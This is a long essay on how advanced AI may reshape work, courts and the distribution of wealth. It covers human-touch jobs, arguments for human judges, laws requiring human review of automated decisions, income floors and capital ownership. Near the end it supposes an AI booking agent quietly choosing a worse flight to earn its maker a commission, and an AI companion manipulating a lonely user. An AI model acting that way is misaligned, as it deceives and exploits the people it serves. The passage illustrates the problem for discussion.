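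Comparing recordings with concerts shows whether people will pay for the performer to be in the room. Some will, and better sound equipment has made concerts more fun. The comparison doesn't directly test whether people prefer humans to machines, since both the record and the concert feature a human. Music that an AI composes and sings removes the human as well, and we can't tell from the history of the phonograph how listeners will respond to that.

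In most crafts, machines replaced the maker altogether. Before industrialization, Imas writes, people knew the weaver who made their shirt and the baker who made their bread, and the maker's reputation was part of what they bought. Factories then broke each craft into standard steps, and a machine-made shirt or chair met the same basic need for a tiny fraction of the price. Imas thinks artisans lost their customers because most families couldn't afford to pay extra for a maker they knew, even though they still cared who made their clothes. He expects spending to move back toward human-made goods once everyone can easily afford the machine-made ones.

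Imas uses Armani to show what that might look like. The company makes its ready-to-wear clothes with industrial machines, but its most expensive suits involve a good deal of human work, even though machines could copy both the fit and the look. He thinks the human work remains because it gives the suits their value. Some of those customers may only want the brand, so it would be useful to know how much less they would pay for an identical machine-made suit with the same label.

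Trammell's argument about new products suggests a gloomier explanation for what happened to artisans. Cheap shirts left people with more money, but they spent much of it on things artisans couldn't have made, such as cars and phones. He accepts that people will sometimes pay extra for a product's origins, as they do for champagne from Champagne or ale brewed by Trappist monks. But as other kinds of food have arrived in Italian-American neighborhoods, Italian food has become a smaller part of what people eat there, which could happen without anyone liking it less.

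Imas and Trammell should expect different things from the clothing market today. Most families in rich countries have been able to afford factory-made shirts for decades, so if Imas is right, handmade clothes might already be winning back some customers. He could reply that these families still struggle with rent and tuition, and AI would have to make them much richer before they started hiring tailors. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes his forecast hard to test in advance.

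### How many jobs involve a human touch

The arts, entertainment and recreation make up about 1.1 percent of US GDP and roughly 1 percent of all pay. These figures include casinos and gyms, so the share for musicians, actors and athletes is smaller. If theirs are the jobs that people will always want humans to do, very few workers have them.

The wider group that Imas counts, from teachers to hotel staff, accounts for nearly 50 million jobs, or about 31 percent of the American total. Human-centered work can therefore look like a very small or a major part of the economy, depending mostly on whether one counts only performers or everyone who serves the public.

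Neither group matches the jobs that exist because customers want a human. The narrow one leaves out nurses whose patients enjoy their company, and the wide one includes restaurant dishwashers, whom diners never meet. Trammell thinks hairdressing, nursing and teaching have kept their workers mainly because nothing else could do the work. Once machines can, these workers' only advantage will be that they are human. If that were enough to save one in ten of Imas's 50 million jobs, about 3 percent of American workers would have one, and if it saved half, 16 percent would. Even if it saved all of them, the number of such jobs would have to more than triple to employ every American worker.

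How people spend money as they get richer gives some idea of whether it could grow that much. Imas cites a 2022 government survey in which the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth. The gap was much wider for things like eating out, entertainment and education. Suppose a poor household spends $30,000 a year, including $1,500 at restaurants, which is 5 percent of its budget. A rich household would then spend $129,000. If it spent six times as much at restaurants, or $9,000, that would be about 7 percent of its budget.

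These figures support Imas's claim that richer people want more services of this kind, but as with childcare, they don't show that the human is what people are paying for. A restaurant bill pays for the food and the rent as well as the waiter, and entertainment spending includes televisions. Rich households also tend to be larger, with more children to send to college, and much of what tuition buys is a degree.

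People may also keep doing an activity, and keep wanting others to do it, even if few of them are paid for it. Many people knit for pleasure, but hardly anyone makes a living from it. Chess has millions of players and a large audience, but perhaps fifty people can make a living from playing. Nursing and teaching are better placed to provide paid work for many people, because a nurse can't sit with a million patients the way a grandmaster can play for a million viewers.

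But nurses and teachers could lose work to people who do it for free, just as chess players play each other for free. Many parents pay for childcare only because they have jobs, and many families pay for a nursing home because nobody is free to look after a grandparent. If machines took over most other work, more people would have time to provide this care themselves. Children and grandparents would still have human care, perhaps more of it, but fewer people would earn a wage for providing it.

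## Moral and legal reasons to reserve decisions for people

Parents who want a human to look after their children can hire one or do it themselves, but a defendant can't choose her judge. If a person should decide cases like hers, there has to be a rule requiring it. Susskind calls this kind of restriction a moral limit on automation. People have argued for such limits on machines that would fire weapons, pass sentence, make life-or-death medical decisions or teach. Much of the philosophical work on these limits concerns judges.

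### Four arguments for a human judge

One argument comes from Immanuel Kant's view of people as rational beings. Sentencing takes moral judgment, which only a rational being can exercise, and a machine can at most copy the results. A human should therefore pass sentence, even if a machine would have chosen the same number of years.

The philosopher John Tasioulas argues in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2024) that a judge should reach a decision because the law requires it, and not merely happen to reach the decision that the law requires. His argument starts from people's ability to step back from their desires, weigh the reasons for an action and act on their own judgment. Law respects this ability by announcing rules in advance, so that people can take them into account, and then applying those same rules. Tasioulas describes an AI that learned to tell wolves from huskies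 by checking for snow in the picture, so it could be right nearly every time for the wrong reason. A program called Lex Machina apparently predicts the outcome of US patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using details such as the names of the judges and law firms. Few people would accept losing a case because of their law firm's name, even if a human judge would also have ruled against them.

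In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that an AI could not make a valid ruling even if it perfectly predicted how a good judge would rule. Its prediction would still come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and a valid ruling needs reasons of a different kind.

The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas quotes, replies that we should "consider the output, not the method". He would let an AI decide cases if a panel of expert lawyers found its written judgments at least as persuasive as those of human judges. Human judges may also decide by instinct and find their reasons afterward. Recent AI models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and if researchers could show that this reasoning produces the verdict, the comparison with huskies would be much weaker. Kant's premise would remain, but it is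 hard to test. Tasioulas applies this premise even to AGI as the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes it, because such a system would pursue its goals without judging whether they were worth pursuing.

Accountability is a separate reason to want a human to decide. Someone who loses her freedom deserves a decision-maker who answers for that decision. Only someone who has committed to a decision can answer for it, and a machine can't commit itself to anything. The best objection is that people designed the machine and put it in the courtroom, so they can answer for it, much as an official answers for Diella in Albania. Tasioulas accepts that this matters but thinks it is a different kind of responsibility. The officials who adopt a system answer to everyone it affects as a group, often for decisions they didn't foresee, while a judge answers to the person in front of her. He thinks this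 personal accountability is part of why people want their day in court even when they expect to lose. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would rather have the algorithm herself, reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even though they know a human might make more errors.

Tasioulas also sees value in what he calls solidarity, or reciprocity, between judge and judged. They live under the same law and can follow it for reasons they understand. At a trial the defendant makes her case, and the judge shows that he has considered it. If a trial should be such an exchange, and a machine can't take part in one, the judge should be human. The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson make a related point, summarized in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. In a democracy the person judging "could, after all, have been any of us", and someone who might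 one day stand trial has reason to take the decision seriously.

Many real courts fall well short of this, since few judges stand trial and a hurried judge may barely listen. Tasioulas answers that a human court could at least live up to the ideal, which gives people a hope that a machine can't offer. But that hope does little for people who never get a hearing, and for some of them the realistic alternative to a machine may be no judge at all. According to figures Tasioulas cites, only 46 percent of the world's population lives under the protection of the law, and Brazil's courts have a backlog of 100 million cases.

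An argument about democratic legitimacy covers government as a whole. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms limit people's opportunities to take part in public decisions and to understand them. He models his argument on David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know the most. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Public decisions that people must obey are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand the grounds for them.
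2. Algorithms may make better decisions than people do, by methods that people can't follow.
3. The more a government relies on such algorithms, the less its citizens can take part or understand.
4. Government by algorithm therefore threatens legitimacy, even when its decisions are good.

Danaher doubts that either resisting such systems or adapting to them would work without putting other valuable things at risk. Part of the problem may be easier to solve than he suggests. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes algorithms that are too complex to follow from those that companies keep secret, and a law could force companies to disclose the secret ones.

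*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that secrecy or complexity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to a breach of some duty to the public, and that algorithms don't seem to have such duties. But the officials who put an algorithm in charge do, so this objection mostly moves the problem to them. A better objection may be that citizens can't follow much of what human governments do either. Few voters understand the models a central bank uses to set interest rates, but voters can read the central bankers' explanations, and their representatives can question and replace the bankers.

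*Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) identifies another value, people's ability to resist those who govern them, and argues that it would matter even in an ideal democracy. A bailiff can refuse to evict a family, but a lender's software can disable someone's car after a missed payment without anyone having the chance to refuse.

### If the machine makes half as many mistakes

Susskind tests arguments for reserving decisions for people by asking whether they appeal, even partly, to results. Those that do weaken as machines improve. One example is the claim that human judges explain their decisions better, since a machine might one day give clearer explanations. An argument that rests purely on process isn't affected by better machines, but the people who hold it must accept worse results when machines would do better.

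Suppose a judge sentences 1,000 people a year and gets 100 of the sentences wrong, while a machine would get 50 wrong. If half of the mistakes in each case are sentences one year too long, the judge gives 50 people an extra year in prison and the machine would give 25 people an extra year. Someone who prefers the judge because they care only about process has to defend 25 more years of imprisonment for each year the judge hears cases, and would have to defend 50 if the machine never made a mistake.

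Tasioulas takes a more moderate view. He thinks better results could outweigh the value of a human judge, and that people should settle the question case by case. On this view, each defendant in the human court gets a person who hears her out and answers for the sentence, but she also faces an extra 5 percent chance of a wrong sentence. It might be reasonable to accept that added risk for a fine but not for a life sentence.

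Susskind thinks that enough technological progress must eventually defeat any mixed argument. That isn't quite right in this example, because a machine can at most avoid all 100 of the judge's mistakes. The extra risk from having a human judge can therefore never exceed 10 percent, and anyone who would accept that risk can keep the judge however good machines become. Medicine has no such limit, because a machine might cure patients whom no doctor can.

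The argument then depends on how bad the human judges are, and some are very bad. Tasioulas cites a study of the US asylum system, which assigns applications to judges at random. One judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. If the two saw similar applicants, then on average they decided at least 41.5 percent of their cases wrongly, whatever the right admission rate was. An applicant assigned to either judge might well prefer a machine, though these two judges are extremes.

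The example also treats all mistakes as equally bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that an algorithm gives the same answer in identical cases, which removes the randomness in the asylum system. But an algorithm can also be wrong in the same way every time. If its 50 mistakes all fell on one kind of defendant, many people would think that worse than 100 mistakes scattered at random. A judge's error rate is also hard to measure. A court can check whether someone it released committed another crime, but no later event reveals how many years a burglar deserved.

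### Laws that already require a person

Several laws already reserve decisions for people, although most require only that a person take some part. The oldest major one is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in and contest the result.

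The word "solely" is difficult because a bank could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click a button. European regulators have said that token involvement doesn't count, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Even so, outsiders can't easily tell whether an underwriter weighed the score or just followed it.

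Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead regulates how AI systems are designed. Once it applies, makers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending and courts, will have to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the danger of trusting it too much, and override or stop it. For most systems, however, the article doesn't require a person to make each decision, so a system could comply even if its overseers never used their power to overrule it.

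Illinois enacted a stricter law in August 2025. It bars licensed therapists from letting AI "make independent therapeutic decisions" or conduct therapy with clients directly. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, and to draft treatment plans if they review and approve them. The law covers only services presented as therapy, so a person can still discuss her divorce with a general chatbot.

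California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on September 30, 2026. From July 1, 2027, employers "shall not rely solely on" an automated system to discipline or fire someone (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). If they rely on one "primarily", they must "direct a human to corroborate the decision", for example with personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the system's output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The worker must also receive a notice and can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

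National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of an AI that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. If a reviewer checks her file and finds that she was on protected leave, the company can't fire her based on the AI's output. An earlier, weaker version of the bill didn't require the reviewer to overturn the AI's result, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*.

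The law still leaves employers considerable discretion. It doesn't define "primarily", although an employer who claims to have relied on the system only slightly may have to prove it in court. The reviewer can corroborate a decision with the same data the system used, so both could rely on a faulty timecard, and the law sets no minimum time for a review. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, compared with up to $10,000 in Illinois. Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, because legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The law also doesn't cover hiring, so an AI manager like Luna could still reject applicants without human involvement.

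The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists other roles that the state reserved for people on the same day. Lawyers may not fully hand over core work such as drafting briefs to AI, and public comments at local government meetings must come from real people. Another law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The rule about public comments is unusual because it protects people's unpaid role as citizens.

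### Does the person who signs really decide?

Most of these laws assume that a person who can overrule a machine will do so when it is wrong. Ben Green challenged this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect. They often follow bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they may make the result worse. Green thinks the policies can also do harm, because a nominal human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and then blame the person who approved the decision. He proposes instead that agencies show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

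Newer experiments mostly support him. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues had people act as judges with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Mistaken advice did more damage when participants saw it before forming their own judgment than when they saw it afterward. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues gave 528 people a résumé-screening task. Without AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI favored one race, participants favored the same candidates up to 90 percent of the time.

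These participants weren't real judges or recruiters, and nobody's freedom or job depended on their choices. Tasioulas mentions some skepticism about whether judges would defer to algorithms as readily when sentencing. But judges also have a heavier workload than volunteers in an experiment, and more reason to save time.

The results of Agudo and colleagues suggest having the judge write down a sentence before she sees the machine's, but this would lose most of the time the machine was supposed to save. Some Chinese courts reportedly do the reverse. According to *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, a platform called Phoenix analyzes the case and drafts a judgment, which the judge then reviews and signs. The Chinese newspaper Global Times reported that courts had used it for over 15,000 cases and that it raised efficiency by nearly 40 percent. If this means judges handled 40 percent more cases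 in the same time, each case still took about 70 percent as long as before, much longer than signing a draft takes. The underwriter who signs three hundred decisions in an eight-hour day, by contrast, has only 96 seconds for each. How often judges changed the draft would be a better sign of who was deciding, but the efficiency figure doesn't measure that.

Even a conscientious reviewer may not improve on a good machine. Suppose the judge in the earlier example reviews all 1,000 of the machine's sentences and corrects 20 of the 50 wrong ones. If she also wrongly changes 20 of the 950 right ones, about 2 percent, the court makes as many mistakes as it would have without her. Accuracy is then no reason to keep her, but anyone who wants a person to answer for each sentence still has a reason, as long as she really considers each case. Tasioulas worries that such careful review would get harder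 over time, because people who no longer decide cases themselves may lose the skill to criticize a machine's decisions.

### Can a state or a profession hold out?

Nearly every US state lets drivers pump their own gasoline, but New Jersey has banned it since 1949, officially for safety reasons. Oregon, the only other state with a broad ban, dropped it in 2023. New Jersey's law has therefore kept attendants in work for more than 75 years after a cheaper alternative became available. An attendant who earns $18 an hour and fills twelve cars an hour with 12 gallons each adds about 12 cents a gallon, a cost small enough for drivers to tolerate. The jobs are also easier to protect because drivers can't buy their gasoline from stations overseas.

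The ban on self-service gas is a good precedent for keeping people employed but not for keeping them in control, because an attendant decides only when to stop pumping. A law that reserves the job of judge for people protects human control, which is more important, and it may be about as easy to maintain. Criminal courts have no competitors, since a defendant can't take her trial to a country with faster machines. Companies with a contract dispute, however, can agree to use private arbitration instead. If AI arbitrators were quicker and cheaper, the human courts might keep their judges but lose much of their business.

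Employers face more competition. A company that must review each firing has higher costs than a rival in a state without that rule, and it can lobby against the rule or move. Some of this pressure is visible in California. Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported that Newsom vetoed the first version of the No Robo Bosses Act in October 2025 because he considered it too broad. That version would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The version he signed dropped all three and makes exceptions where federal defense, space or aircraft contracts require an automated system.

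The law still passed, with final votes of 53 to 14 in the Assembly and 28 to 10 in the Senate. The state's union federation sponsored it and the business group CalChamber led the opposition, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Organized workers can therefore win such a rule now, and a review that takes a manager an hour is unlikely to drive many companies out of California. The unions may find it harder to defend the rule later, because part of their influence comes from employers needing their members.

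Citizens have also stopped a system already in use. The Dutch government used a program called SyRI to search its records for signs of benefit fraud until campaigners sued and won in 2020. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) treats the campaign as a model for how people can restore public debate about algorithms, but warns that officials under pressure to be efficient tend to see such criticism as a challenge to their authority.

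Professions have an advantage over voters and unions because they help decide who may practice. A medical board can take away the license of a doctor who lets a machine make her diagnoses, and doctors have their own reasons to support that rule, including their incomes. The public therefore can't assume that every task a profession reserves for itself needs a human. If the rule keeps prices high, people who can't afford a professional will look for help elsewhere. Illinois can punish a therapist who lets AI treat her clients, but a person who can't pay for therapy may talk to a chatbot anyway, with no therapist to supervise it.

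## Whether everyone's needs could be met

No rule about human judgment will help a person who can't afford a therapist. In an AI-run society, many more people might have no wage to pay for therapy, food or housing. They could still have everything they need, but only if the economy produced enough, some arrangement got the output to people who hadn't earned it, and whoever controlled the machines had a lasting reason to keep that arrangement going. Discussions of abundance are usually about the first condition, which is probably the easiest to meet.

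### Keynes's forecast

The best-known prediction of abundance dates from the start of the Great Depression. Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. Keynes relied mainly on compound growth, since capital that grows by 2 percent a year becomes more than seven times as large in a century. He thought people could solve the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, if there were no major wars and the population didn't grow much. They would then share the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week.

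Keynes was right about output. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, found that Britain's GDP per person in 2011 was already a little over five times its 1931 level. But men's average working week had fallen only from about 48 hours to about 35. A 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect 58 percent more lifetime hours of leisure and housework than one in 1931, and over two-thirds of the increase came in retirement. Crafts thinks people kept working so much partly to save for retirement.

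Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people have, from relative needs, which we feel only because we want to be above others. He thought growth could satisfy the absolute ones. Britain now produces five times as much per person as it did when he wrote, yet some people there still can't afford to heat their homes. One explanation, in Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, is that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. If so, Keynes underestimated how much meeting everyone's absolute needs depends on who gets the output.

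### What an income floor would cost

An income floor is a minimum income that everyone would receive. In 2025 the world produced $118.35 trillion, or about $14,406 for each of its 8.22 billion people, according to the World Bank. A floor of $10 a day would come to $3,650 a year, or 25 percent of output per person.

This overstates the cost, because a dollar buys more in Nigeria than in Norway. Economists correct for this by measuring output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices. On that basis, world output per person was about $25,955 in 2025, according to International Monetary Fund projections in StatisticsTimes' *Gross World Product per capita* (2025). The table shows the share of world output that three floors would take.

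| Floor per person | Share at market exchange rates | Share at purchasing power parity | Share at purchasing power parity after a tenfold rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 a day | 8% | 4% | 0.4% |
| $10 a day | 25% | 14% | 1.4% |
| $40 a day | 101% | 56% | 5.6% |

Forty dollars a day is slightly below the official US poverty line for someone who lives alone. Paying that to everyone in the world would take more than half of what the world now produces, which is hardly realistic. If output per person were ten times as large, the same payment would take less than 6 percent. A tenfold rise takes 78 years at 3 percent annual growth, but about nine years at 30 percent, a rate that is possible in some models of full automation.

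Topping up only the incomes that fall below the floor would cost much less. The World Bank estimates that 10.4 percent of people lived on less than $3 a day in 2024. Even if they had no income, raising them to $3 would take about half of one percent of world output. That year, the main donor countries gave about a third of one percent of their national income in foreign aid for all purposes. Some of the poorest people live in war zones where money is hard to deliver, but the world produces enough to end extreme poverty and hasn't done so. More output would make a floor easier to afford, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone paid for it.

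GDP could rise tenfold without a tenfold rise in food or housing. If most of the growth went into data centers and machines that build other machines, people could have little more to consume than before.

### Energy, land and rank

*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins et al., 2020) estimates the energy needed to provide the basics of a decent life, such as food, a home at a comfortable temperature, clean water, health care, schooling, transport and a phone. With the most efficient technology available, this would take about 15 gigajoules per person per year, roughly what a 500-watt heater uses running continuously. For the 10 billion people expected in 2050, the total would be 149 exajoules a year, about 60 percent less than the world uses now.

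Later estimates are similar. *Decent living gaps and energy needs around the world* (Jarmo Kikstra and colleagues, 2021) puts the need at 156 exajoules a year, plus 290 exajoules in total to build the homes, roads and other infrastructure that people lack. *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?* (Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan, 2024) concludes that 30 percent of current energy and resource use could support 8.5 billion people. These results agree partly because the researchers used similar lists of needs. The estimates describe what is technically possible if nearly everyone lives modestly in an efficient home, which would require rebuilding much of the world's housing.

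There is enough energy for everyone's needs, but machines could outbid people for it, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. A data center that draws one gigawatt uses about as much energy as two million people would need at the level Millward-Hopkins and colleagues describe.

Other things would stay scarce however much machines produced. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) mentions land, minerals, human attention and positional goods, among others. Suppose a town has 100 houses by the sea and 1,000 families who want one. If AI makes every family ten times richer, 900 of them will still have to live somewhere else, and the houses will cost a lot more. Builders could put up apartment towers to give more families a sea view, but no amount of building would let everyone live on the best street.

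A home near a hospital may be an absolute need in Keynes's sense, unlike a house by the sea. If rents near hospitals rose along with the incomes of the rich, a floor of $40 a day could stop covering them. A government would have to adjust the floor to housing costs or build enough housing to keep them down. Forethought's essay on labor and luxury adds another kind of scarce good, new inventions that nobody can yet mass-produce. For example, the first doses of a new cancer drug would go to only some of the patients who need it, and someone would have to decide which ones.

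### Who would own the machines?

The economist Wassily Leontief once imagined an economy so automated that it needed only one worker, to flip the switch. In Kuttner's (2026) retelling in *What Will Everyone Do for a Living?*, Leontief asked who would then get all the wealth and what everyone else would do for a living.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel try to work out who would get the wealth. They begin with the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when this process corrected itself. As the rich bought more machines, there were fewer workers to use each one, so each machine earned less and wages rose. This correction would disappear if more machines no longer raised wages, as in Restrepo's model.

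Suppose two families have equal fortunes that earn 10 percent a year, and neither has any other income. One saves 90 percent of what it earns and the other saves half. After 50 years the first family is about 6.5 times as rich as the second, and after 100 years it is about 42 times as rich. In an economy that needs workers, the first family's investments would also raise the wages of a third family that owns nothing. In a fully automated economy, the third family may gain nothing from them.

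The wealth people have now would determine how rich each family was at the start. Economists often measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, the US figure for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

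Trammell and Patel expect worse than that, because poorer families tend to own the wrong kind of capital. The poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house does not help make robots or chips. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stocks at all. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so only founders, employees and large investors can own shares in them directly. Private firms held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today.

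Full automation could be even harder on poor countries. In recent decades they have grown faster than rich ones on average, because they could import modern equipment and had underused workers to run it. If equipment no longer needed workers, a country's income would depend mostly on how much capital it had when automation arrived. Valuable minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries. A generous basic income in the United States would not help someone in Malawi, so meeting everyone's needs would take large transfers between countries as well as within them.

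In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson replies that this future sounds pretty good for everyone. He argues that if robots can do every job, they can do every job for everybody, and he asks whether it would matter who owned them. He also finds it implausible that such capable AI would still obey human owners under the property laws of 2025. If abundance arrived, he expects people's ideas about property would change. He thinks Trammell and Patel are really worried that people with everything they need would still mind that others had more. But he argues that if envy survives, so will people's desire for one another's work, which would create jobs.

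Thompson is right that inequality is different from unmet need. If one person made a trillion dollars a year, someone making a millionth as much would still make a million. But robots that could supply everyone might still supply only those who can pay, just as farms today grow enough food for everyone while some people go hungry. Property law may well change, but it could change to favor the robots' owners if they have the most influence over lawmakers.

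### Would the owners need customers?

One argument that owners would have to share the wealth is that otherwise nobody could buy what their machines made. Imas once described how an economy might shrink for this reason. A company that replaces its workers saves on wages, but if every company does so, customers have no wages to spend, sales fall, and companies produce less. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, likewise think that mass unemployment would require a wealth tax and a basic income, partly to keep up demand for what AI produces.

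When companies stop paying wages, the money goes to their owners as profit. Suppose companies sell $100 of goods, pay $60 in wages and keep $40 as profit. If machines replace the workers, profits rise to $100. Total spending falls only if the owners don't spend or invest the extra $60. They could spend it on more machines, which other machines would build. The economy Trammell and Patel describe grows this way, with owners who save nearly everything.

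A slump could still occur if wages disappeared faster than owners found things to invest in. Society would then give up very little by giving people money, because idle machines could make the goods they bought. Once the machines were busy, however, an owner would have no selfish reason to give away money in the hope of getting it back as sales. An owner who gives a man $100 and then sells him $100 worth of groceries has the same money as before and fewer groceries. The need for customers might therefore persuade owners to support payments during a crisis, but not permanently.

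### Taxes, public ownership and basic income

Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes. This would spread ownership as well as income. It would also slow growth, because people would have less reason to save, and in an automated economy saving determines how fast the number of machines increases.

A bigger difficulty is that capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She leaves her existing machines where they are but puts all her new investment in the other country. If her capital earns 5 percent a year, it takes almost a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one. If it earns 100 percent, as it might if machines rapidly built more machines, it takes less than a year. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, perhaps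 into international waters or outer space, because they wouldn't need skilled workers nearby.

A single worldwide tax would solve this, but governments would have to enforce it against countries that refused to join. Governments can now punish a small tax haven fairly cheaply, because a country with few people has a small economy. A haven full of machines that built more machines could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI might help governments monitor one another and keep their promises, but they call this hope "tenuous".

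Taxes on land and other natural resources avoid both problems, since a landlord can't move his land abroad and the tax doesn't reduce how much land there is. Trammell and Patel think such taxes would raise too little to limit inequality, because they can't take more than the roughly 5 percent of income that resources earn. The same taxes could do much more to meet people's needs. Five percent of current world output is about $2 a day for each person. If output rose tenfold and the share stayed the same, it would be about $20 a day. But countries with valuable land and minerals would have to share the money with countries that had little of either, and would probably resist.

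Governments could instead own some of the machines. Suppose output per person rises tenfold, all of it goes to capital, and a public fund owns a tenth of the capital. The fund would earn about $14,400 a year for each person, as much as the world now produces per person. It would have to reinvest some of that to keep its share as private fortunes grew. The government would also have to buy the fund's stake before the price rose, or else seize it. The main danger is that whoever controlled the government would also control the fund. If the government owned everything, people who fell out with it would have no other source of income.

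A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. It is simple to run, and nobody loses it by taking a job. But taxes or a public fund would have to pay for it, and people would depend on a payment that a later government could cut. Trials can show how people respond to the money, but not whether a government would keep paying it for fifty years.

Giving people capital instead would make them less dependent, but they could lose it. If there were no wages, someone who gambled away their shares could never earn them back, and their children would inherit nothing. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people spent their capital. A share in a public fund that pays dividends but can't be sold would avoid this problem, as long as the law kept protecting it.

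### Institutions and wants

O'Neill and colleagues argue that whether AGI leads to plenty for everyone depends mainly on the economic system. They belong to the post-growth movement, which holds that rich countries should pursue well-being within environmental limits instead of higher GDP. They think AGI could bring either extreme inequality or "radical abundance for all", and that inequality is more likely under capitalism. Markets supply people who can pay, and when a factory becomes more efficient, its owners usually produce more instead of using less energy. O'Neill and colleagues would limit the energy data centers use and provide universal public services. They prefer guaranteed jobs in fields like education and mental health support to a basic income, which they fear would leave people without purpose.

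O'Neill and colleagues are right that more output isn't enough to meet everyone's needs, as the persistence of extreme poverty shows. It is less clear that governments should give up growth, because everyone above a floor of $40 a day would fiercely resist paying for it out of current output. O'Neill and colleagues also can't cite a country with a post-growth economy, so they have to argue from incentives.

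They add that AGI might make economic planning work better. Critics of planning have long argued that no government could do the calculations needed to run an economy without prices, but a powerful AI perhaps could. O'Neill and colleagues propose that citizens choose directly among options that AI works out. But a planner also has to find out what people want and have a reason to provide it, and better calculation wouldn't make an indifferent government feed its people.

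Markets have their own problem finding out what people want. The main theoretical argument for them is the first welfare theorem, which states that in a competitive market that meets certain conditions, nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) points out that the theorem takes people's preferences as given and assumes that they make their own choices. AI could undermine both assumptions by changing what people want and by choosing for them.

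Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book her a flight. One flight is worth $80 more to her than its price, and another is worth $70 more, but the second airline pays the agent's maker a $15 commission. If the agent counts the commission as well as her benefit, it books the second flight, and she loses $10 of benefit without knowing it. Or suppose an AI companion persuades a lonely man that he needs a more expensive AI companion. Even if he is delighted with it, that isn't good evidence that he is better off. Ruan warns that AI could become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create.

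Perrier proves that a version of the theorem still holds if markets or rules deal with every such effect, which is a demanding condition. Even the original theorem doesn't guarantee that everyone will have enough, because an economy in which one person owns everything can be efficient in this sense. If AI could steer people's spending, a cash floor might also fail some recipients. Providing clinics and housing directly would protect them from some of this manipulation, but officials, or the AIs advising them, would then decide what people need.

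### Why would a government keep paying?

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, like Kulveit and colleagues, expect governments to neglect people whose work they no longer need. They argue that governments now build schools and hospitals partly because educated, healthy workers produce more and pay more tax, and that AI could remove that reason. The title comes from the "resource curse", the observation that many countries dependent on oil or minerals have corrupt governments and poor citizens.

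Equatorial Guinea fits the argument well. Companies found large oil fields there in the 1990s, and its GDP per person became one of the highest in Africa. Yet about 77 percent of the population lived below the national poverty line, according to a 2006 survey. President Teodoro Obiang has ruled since he seized power in 1979.

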